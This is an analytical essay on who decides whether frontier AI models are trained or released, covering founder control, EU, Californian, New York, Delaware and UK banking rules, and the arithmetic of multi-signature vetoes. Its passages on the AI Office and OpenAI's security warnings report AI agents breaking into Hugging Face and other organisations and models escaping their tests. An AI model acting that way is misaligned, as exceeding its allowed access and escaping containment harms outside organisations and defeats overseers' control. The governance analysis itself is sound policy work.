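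Some evidence suggests that founder control doesn't hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not explain the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. The figures also measure only shareholder returns, and a company can produce good returns while putting other people at risk.

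The record on AI gives the argument less support. Zuckerberg has used his freedom largely to move faster. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $140 billion on capital projects in 2026, and in the third quarter it spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in. Shareholders who disliked this could not make him slow down. Musk was equally secure when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety documentation. Nolan notes that in 2025 Google also dropped a pledge not to pursue AI weapons or other AI whose main purpose was to cause harm.

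None of these three companies is known to have held back a frontier model while its investors were pressing for release. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model after the founders had secured their 50.1%, but the share price rose that day, so they didn't need the protection. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under a chief executive with no controlling stake. These cases are too few to show that founder control makes releases riskier, but they show that a company can be cautious without it.

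The investors allege that Zuckerberg, while negotiating with his directors, threatened to block new voting shares. If he did, he was prepared to restrict Meta's funding for AI rather than lose control. A founder who puts control ahead of funding could also stop a dangerous model at great expense, but only if he personally believed it was dangerous.

Libbey argues for a separate vote of the other shareholders when a founder wants to change the share structure. Such votes would have blocked earlier plans at Google and Facebook (now Meta). In 2012, more than 85% of the votes from Google's one-vote shares opposed a new nonvoting class, and in 2016 more than 70% of the shares held by Facebook shareholders without a conflict of interest opposed a similar plan. Both plans passed because of the founders' votes. Google settled a lawsuit over its plan and issued the shares. Facebook abandoned its plan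 in 2017, five days before a trial over it was due to begin.

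## What the law requires of senior managers and boards

The laws on frontier AI in Europe, California and New York apply mainly to companies rather than individuals, and they let each company choose who approves a release. Delaware's corporate law doesn't mention AI, but it can make individual directors and officers liable for ignoring a serious danger. A British law for banks goes much further in holding individual managers responsible.

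| Law | Who must decide | Who must oversee | Who pays for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Company chooses | A board committee or independent body, in the Code's recommended structure | Company: up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company: up to $1 million per violation |
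| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Delaware corporate law | Board, which can delegate | Board, and officers within their own areas | Directors and officers in principle, often insurers in practice |
| UK Senior Managers Regime, for finance | A named manager is responsible for each area | Board and regulators | The manager as well as the company |

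### Europe's rules on accepting risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet that duty. A company that signs the Code defines in advance how much risk it will accept, and adds a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than they look. It may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But the company both writes and applies the criteria, so a chief executive could control both steps.

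The Code's rules on responsibility do more to divide power. In the structure it recommends, a board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and can't also run research or products. An internal auditor or someone similar checks the whole system for the board. A company that does all this counts as meeting the requirement, but companies may divide the responsibilities differently.

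A chief executive is responsible for research and products, so under this structure they couldn't also be the monitor. But the Code doesn't give the monitor a veto, and the board committee oversees "processes and measures", which doesn't require it to approve each model. A chief executive can therefore keep final authority under the Code. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly for EU law, leaves that authority with the company's chief executive.

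The Code may be more useful for the records it creates. For each model, the company must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. It must also keep a record of its key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request. European officials could therefore ask OpenAI who approved GPT-6 Astra, which the company has not made public. However, the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before its release. The report is due only by the release date, and the company can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later.

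The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta still has to obey the Act, but it doesn't have to adopt the Code's division of responsibilities.

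### What the Commission can do about a bad decision

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and require safeguards. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It prefers to start with technical discussions, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Commission can make commitments that a company offers in these discussions legally binding. In principle, a company could settle a case by promising that a chief risk officer would have to approve future releases.

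The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

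The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission will have much less power over decisions about training and internal use than over releases.

The company would pay any fine. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year, so the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Dario Amodei's share of that, through his stake in the company, would be about $28 million, or 0.2% of the stake's value at the last private funding round. He would probably worry more about being forced to withdraw a leading model.

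### California and New York leave the decider to the company

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a framework that covers ten subjects, two of which concern decisions. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how its "internal governance practices" ensure that it follows its own procedures. The law doesn't require a board vote, an independent safety officer or a named decision-maker, so a framework that gave the chief executive every decision could comply.

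The company must follow its own framework. If the framework requires an internal review before each release, a chief executive who skips the review exposes the company to a penalty of up to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

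The law's rules on staff reports may restrain a chief executive more. Employees who work on the most serious risks must have an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. A complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the rest of the board. Anthropic's own policy doesn't guarantee this. If a launch is a week away, however, the quarterly update may not reach the board in time.

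In 2024, California legislators considered making an individual answerable. Their bill, SB 1047, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance. An early version required signing under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that clause, and the governor vetoed the bill.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. According to the New York State Senate, an early version would have required companies to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither rule. Companies must name three people for officials to contact, but those people only have to receive inquiries.

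New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's governance requirements are close to California's, but it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules. The department already requires the highest-ranking executive of each bank and insurer it regulates to sign an annual statement about cybersecurity. It could try something similar for AI, though nobody has tested whether its new powers extend that far.

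### When directors are liable in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, while SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for a decision that turns out badly if they were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in it. The *Caremark* case of 1996 established that directors also have a duty of oversight. They violate it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

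Shareholders who sue directors for failing in their oversight have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, and carelessness is not enough (Goodwin 2019). Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* repeats a common description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money they win usually goes to the company. Someone injured by an attacker who used an AI model would have to bring a different kind of case.

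Two cases show what it takes to get past the first stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Inspections had found increasingly serious problems, but there was no record that the board had ever discussed them, according to Mondaq. The company pointed out that it had followed food regulations. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court replied that this didn't show the directors had their own system for monitoring safety.

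The second case, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), followed the 737 MAX crashes. The court found that shareholders had adequately alleged both failures, namely that Boeing's board had no reporting system of its own for aircraft safety and that it responded inadequately to warnings, including press reports about the crashes, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021). The case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, which was about 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing by January 2020.

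Shapira (2022) sees the Boeing ruling as part of a new era in which courts look more closely at how boards oversee "mission critical" risks. But directors can still defend themselves, even if their company has a bad safety record, if they were paying attention. When shareholders sued Boeing's board again over a later manufacturing failure, the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the claim, partly because the shareholders' own account described the board as attentive to safety.

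The law gives directors of a frontier AI company a much stronger reason to stay informed about catastrophic risk than to stop a release. Such risk is surely critical to the company, so its directors need a way to hear about it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee probably go a long way towards meeting that duty. If OpenAI's directors read an objection from the Safety Advisory Group, discussed it for two hours and let Sam Altman release the model, they would probably be safe from liability even if the objection proved right. Directors who never received the objection might be safe too, if they had made a real effort to set up a reporting system and had no reason to think it was failing.

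Delaware courts are also reluctant to treat ordinary business risk-taking as a failure of oversight. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages. Claims usually do better when the company broke the law. Under SB 53, a board that knowingly lets a chief executive violate the company's safety framework is letting the company break the law. Shareholders might then have a claim worth far more than California's $1 million penalty.

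Proving what the directors knew is also difficult. The shareholder in the Blue Bell case used a legal right to inspect company records, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. In 2025 Delaware limited such inspections mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A shareholder would now have more trouble obtaining an engineer's warning that appeared only in an email to the chief executive.

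### The chief executive's own duty

In the 2021 Boeing case, the court dismissed the claims against the company's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). In a later case, McDonald's shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge ruled in January 2023 that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. They must watch for serious problems in their own areas, which for a chief executive means the whole company, and report them upwards.

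The standard is still bad faith, so a chief executive who weighs a warning and sincerely rejects it has probably not violated the duty. Hiding the warning from the board would carry much more legal risk. But any claim for breach belongs to the company, and its directors normally decide whether to pursue it. The McDonald's case ended about five weeks later, when the judge found that the directors had responded to the problem and dismissed the claims against them. The claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the board was fit to decide whether to sue him. A chief executive with a friendly board therefore has little to fear unless the directors themselves face a serious risk of liability.

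Public benefit status protects directors who delay a profitable model for safety, because they have a duty to balance profit against the public purpose, but it does little to force such a delay. Under Delaware law, people affected by the company have no right to sue over how directors strike this balance, and directors meet the requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject.

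Shareholders can sue over how the board strikes the balance. At a listed company such as Anthropic, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That is far easier than gathering the 10% of votes needed to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. But the legal test is so lenient that a release supported by a detailed Risk Report would almost certainly pass.

### Personal responsibility in British banking

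In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, was meant to make both excuses harder to use. Banks must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators must approve each manager before the manager starts the job. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began.

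One case involved a decision similar to a go/no-go decision. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready, but they didn't fine the chief executive.

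The regime's effect on behaviour is harder to establish. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators that enforce it, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey couldn't show how bankers would have behaved without them.

Better evidence that personal liability matters comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose their own property if a bank failed. New laws protected the property that wives brought into a marriage, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared managers who married before and after the change. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules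 more often, and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. However, the bank managers stood to lose much of their household's wealth, whereas £81,620 would mean almost nothing to the head of a frontier AI company.

### Whether it would work for AI companies

One argument for a similar law is that a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic falls on all its shareholders, while a chief executive who approved a reckless release might keep their job and fortune. A personal ban would be harder for the executive to ignore. It would matter most at SpaceX and Meta, where directors can't remove a controlling founder, or can't make the removal last. In 2025 a British tribunal upheld a ban on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter to a regulator. A similar power over AI executives would give them a strong reason to be honest about safety tests, and regulators could use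 it before a disaster.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable steps. Bank regulators have decades of rules and failures to draw on, but AI companies still disagree about basic tests. OpenAI admitted that its warning line for Critical biological ability was hard to set. An executive could follow common practice and still release a model that causes a catastrophe, and a regulator could punish an executive who made a defensible choice. The regime would therefore work better for enforcing clear duties, such as completing a required review or passing an objection to the board, than for judging whether a risk was worth taking.

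Personal liability could also strengthen the chief executive's authority, which it is supposed to check. Chief executives who faced a ban for bad releases could reasonably argue that nobody else should be able to overrule them. A company could also assign the responsibility to someone junior. If Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer liable, that person could lose their career over a release they had felt unable to block. Cautious people might then refuse the job. A law would have to hold liable the person who actually has the final say, and protect anyone below them who refuses consent.

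Sharma's 2026 proposal would identify whoever overrides a pause at an AI company and set consequences for bypassing safeguards, but it wouldn't require a regulator to approve executives. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to clarify when senior managers in finance are answerable for harm caused by AI. The clarification would cover a bank manager who uses a model carelessly, but not the chief executive who released the model.

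## Making it easier to halt than to proceed

A company can limit its chief executive without waiting for a new law. It could require several people, such as the chief executive, a safety officer and a director from the board's safety committee, to agree before it trains or releases a model, and let any one of them stop it. The chief executive could still refuse without being overruled by the other two, but could no longer approve a model alone.

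The rule makes halting easier than proceeding because a mistaken halt is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release. It also holds a model back when a reviewer doesn't sign because they are ill, badly briefed or afraid. This keeps the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, where it normally was at NASA before the Challenger launch.

### What each extra signature buys

Suppose a chief executive who decides alone passes an unsafe model 20% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time. If three reviewers with the same error rates judge independently and must all approve a model, an unsafe one gets through only if all three miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the chance that at least one of them blocks a safe model rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

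The table applies several rules to 1,000 models, of which 5% are unsafe.

| Who must agree | Unsafe models passed | Safe models blocked | Wrong releases | Wrong delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 20% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Both of two | 4% | 19% | 2 | 181 |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 27 |
| All of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257 |

Compared with leaving the decision to one person, requiring all three signatures prevents 9.6 wrong releases and adds about 162 wrong delays, or about 17 wrong delays for each wrong release prevented. The three-person rule is therefore better if a wrong release does more than about 17 times as much harm as a wrong delay.

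With catastrophic risks, the ratio of the two costs can easily exceed that break-even point. In the earlier example, a delay cost $200 million and a disaster $200 billion. Even if an unsafe model had only a 10% chance of causing the disaster, a wrong release would cost 100 times as much as a wrong delay. But the break-even point depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. If only 1% are unsafe, it rises to about 88, because there are many more safe models that reviewers could block by mistake. A company could therefore reasonably require three signatures only for models that have reached a capability threshold.

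A majority vote makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single decider. This weakens the case for the chief executive's final authority, but also the case for requiring unanimity, which beats a majority vote only when a wrong release is more than about 48 times as bad as a wrong delay. The same threshold applies to adding a third signature where two people already have to agree. If Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) were independent of each other, their two signatures would already prevent eight of the 9.6 wrong releases.

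### Three people reading the same report

In practice, reviewers at an AI company mostly read the same test results, written by the same staff. Suppose the tests completely miss the danger in 10% of unsafe models, so every reviewer passes those. Each reviewer still passes 20% of unsafe models overall, and their other mistakes are independent. Requiring three signatures then lets through 10.1% of unsafe models, instead of the 0.8% it would if all their mistakes were independent. If their false alarms remain independent, the company still suffers all the extra delays, and the break-even point nearly doubles to about 33. A fourth reviewer would hardly help, but letting one of the three commission separate tests would help much more.

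A different problem is that reviewers who share an employer may see the danger and keep quiet. Suppose two of the three work for the chief executive, and each objects only half the time when they believe a model is unsafe. Each would then pass 60% of unsafe models, and the group would pass 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2%. That is nine times the original figure, though still much better than one person's 20%.

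Several events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 suggest this worry is realistic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an essay that the company's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, requiring a new signature would achieve little by itself.

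OpenAI then fired three safety researchers in October. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers have an obvious interest in their version, and outsiders can't easily judge who is right. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, such a dismissal might make a safety officer more hesitant to block a launch.

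### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One of them, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. If each of several people can take an action alone, the person with the most favourable opinion of it decides for everybody. This can happen even if all of them are unbiased and want only what is best for everyone.

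In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action. The estimate equals the true value, *V*, plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, so that *V* is negative, the chance that at least one person takes it anyway is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. Let *V* be −1 and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would make the mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

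AI developers are in a similar position, since any one of them can release a dangerous model whatever the others think. Suppose five companies each have an equally unsafe model, and their reviewers judge independently with the error rates from the earlier example.

| How the five companies decide | Chance that at least one releases the unsafe model |
|---|---|
| One decider at each | 67% |
| Three signatures at one company, one decider at the other four | 59% |
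| Three signatures at four companies, one decider at the fifth | 23% |
| Three signatures at every company | 4% |

The curse is therefore a reason to make vetoes easy when many companies could release a similar model, especially if nobody could undo the release. The table also shows that one company achieves little by adopting easy vetoes alone. Even if all five companies required three signatures, they would all wrongly block a safe model only about 0.15% of the time, so the public would almost always get it from at least one of them.

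But if any member of a group can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group may block too many good actions. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse "with merely the sign reversed" and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. This counts against easy vetoes when only one company can build a useful model, when many people hold a veto, or when delay itself does serious harm.

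People who know about the curse can partly correct for it. In one version of the model, the true values also vary, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone decider should then act whenever their estimate is above zero, but each member of a group of two should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each member of a group of four for one above 1. By the same reasoning, people who share the power to block should use it only when their doubts are serious.

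Giving the whole decision to one person also removes the unilateralist's curse inside a company. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule that the tallest person decides. The rule favours neither action nor inaction, but it offers no protection if that person is biased or mistaken. A chief executive is a better choice, but has a financial interest in the result. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a majority vote does very well, and in practice it can also reduce bias if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

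They also consider who should have a vote, and point out that people who think an action is a bad idea often never acquire the ability to take it, so a vote limited to those who can act leaves them out. An AI company's staff also lacks such people, so an outside reviewer could bring in a view that no employee holds.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support making people conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and that most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember only the mavericks who turned out to be right. The objection is weaker for frontier AI than for most inventions, because a maverick's mistake could affect everyone. Since an engineer who stops a popular launch is also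 a maverick, the objection gives some support to vetoes as well.

### What staff can stop without the chief executive

Anthropic's RSO can apparently block a plan, unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. The RSO also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with Anthropic's policy. An objection during contract review may be more effective than one just before a launch, because the company has not yet promised the model to anyone.

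OpenAI's call in September 2026 for safety documents before training continues would bring it closer to a rule under which everyone must agree. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes an argument that the run is safe enough. It must cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
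2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If a high-priority safety alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers something that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

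The dissent report addresses the problem of shared information well, because somebody has the job of finding what the first team missed. OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety in their performance reviews, which would make caution less risky for their careers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI had begun to apply the recommendations and expected to keep adjusting them.

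The procedure has two limits. First, it covers only training runs, so the chief executive could still approve a release alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", and an argument that a model is safe to train inside a sealed test system doesn't show that it is safe to release. Second, all the leaders with a veto work under Sam Altman. Unless OpenAI changes Appendix B, he keeps the final decision, so their vetoes last only as long as he respects them.

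### Authority, money and consequences

Rohan Sharma's proposal for company boards deals with what happens after somebody stops a model. He suggests a three-part test of whether a company's power to pause would survive commercial pressure.

The first is authority. Sharma wants each company to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts, and who can override it. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, it only partly specified what must change before work restarted. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company would use smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. But it didn't say how much evidence would be enough, which made it easier for people who wanted to restart to argue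 that they had enough.

In the second part, the finance chief would calculate which computing bills continue during a 90-day delay, what the company still owes customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, its forecasts to investors and its staff's pay. Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length for a pause. Anthropic has enough cash to wait that long, but a smaller developer that needed its next launch to pay its bills might be unable to use its power to pause.

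Finally, if management bypasses a safeguard, Sharma wants a prompt report to the board committee, a plan to correct the problem, and clear penalties for unauthorised overrides. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when somebody violates their frameworks, but neither specifies what that would mean for a chief executive. Sharma also suggests that companies buying AI negotiate the right to hear about weakened protections and, where feasible, to leave the contract. This would give customers a reason to enforce the developer's promises.

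Sharma's test is weaker than a rule that everyone must agree, because it allows overrides. If the chief executive can override a pause, the pause is only a recommendation, though a better documented one. If only the board can override it, the chief executive needs the board's consent to continue, and most of the protection remains.

### The people a delay hurts

Delaying a useful model can also harm people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a disaster. For example, hackers might break into a hospital's systems through a software flaw that the delayed model would have found. In the three-signature example, the company wrongly delays 257 safe models instead of 95, and the cost of a wrong delay has to include the harm to people outside the company. If each wrong delay caused $1 billion of such harm, a wrong release would have to cost more than about $17 billion for three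 signatures to be worthwhile.

This is a good reason to keep halts short and narrow. A reviewer's halt on a model could expire after two weeks unless the reviewer renewed it with written reasons. If a wrong delay did half as much harm, a wrong release would need to do only half as much harm for the rule to be worthwhile. Reviewers could also block a general release while letting vetted defenders of computer networks use the model. But the halt shouldn't expire while the company is withholding test results the reviewer asked for, or management could end it by waiting.

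### When a rival keeps going

In the earlier example of two competing companies, a rival would have caused 80% of the disasters anyway, so a release added only a fifth of the original risk. If a wrong release was 100 times as harmful as a wrong delay without the rival, it would be only 20 times as harmful with the rival. That is barely above the ratio of 17 at which three signatures become better than one, and well below the 48 at which they become better than a majority vote. A wrong delay would also do more harm, because customers could move to the rival. In the model of an AI race, a company that gives up a large lead may also make everyone less careful.

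Competition from a rival can defeat the case for requiring unanimity to proceed, but only if the claim about the rival is true. A company could therefore let its chief executive cite a rival as a reason to proceed only if every reviewer accepted the evidence. Anthropic similarly requires wider approval when marginal risk plays a major role.

Shared rules would be a better solution, as the 4% in the table of five companies suggests. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this argument in its November proposal for common limits. It said that its own pause in training and testing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that each company could more easily decide whether to wait if it knew what its rivals had to do. OpenAI wanted the first shared check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but didn't specify how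 a company would pass.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

A veto can also fail because using it is too unpleasant. Each refusal disappoints colleagues who have worked on the model for months, and the reviewer may lose the chief executive's goodwill. A first refusal after several approvals looks like a crisis.

A board could look for signs of this in the reviewer's record of approvals. With the error rates in the example, a reviewer should refuse about 13.5% of models, including safe ones refused by mistake, and would have only about a 5.5% chance of approving 20 in a row. A long run of approvals would be a good reason for the board to ask what the reviewer had wanted to change. It wouldn't prove that the reviewer was afraid, since staff may have fixed the problems before asking for a signature.

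People seem more willing to stop a model when stopping it is routine. According to Zico Kolter, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models far more often by asking for data than by formally requesting a delay. A company could make stopping more routine by pausing work automatically when an alert goes unanswered, so that nobody has to take the blame for the pause. When a person does have to refuse, the company could protect the safety officer with a fixed term and require the board's consent for a dismissal. The officer could then expect to keep the job after refusing, even though refusing would still be unpleasant.
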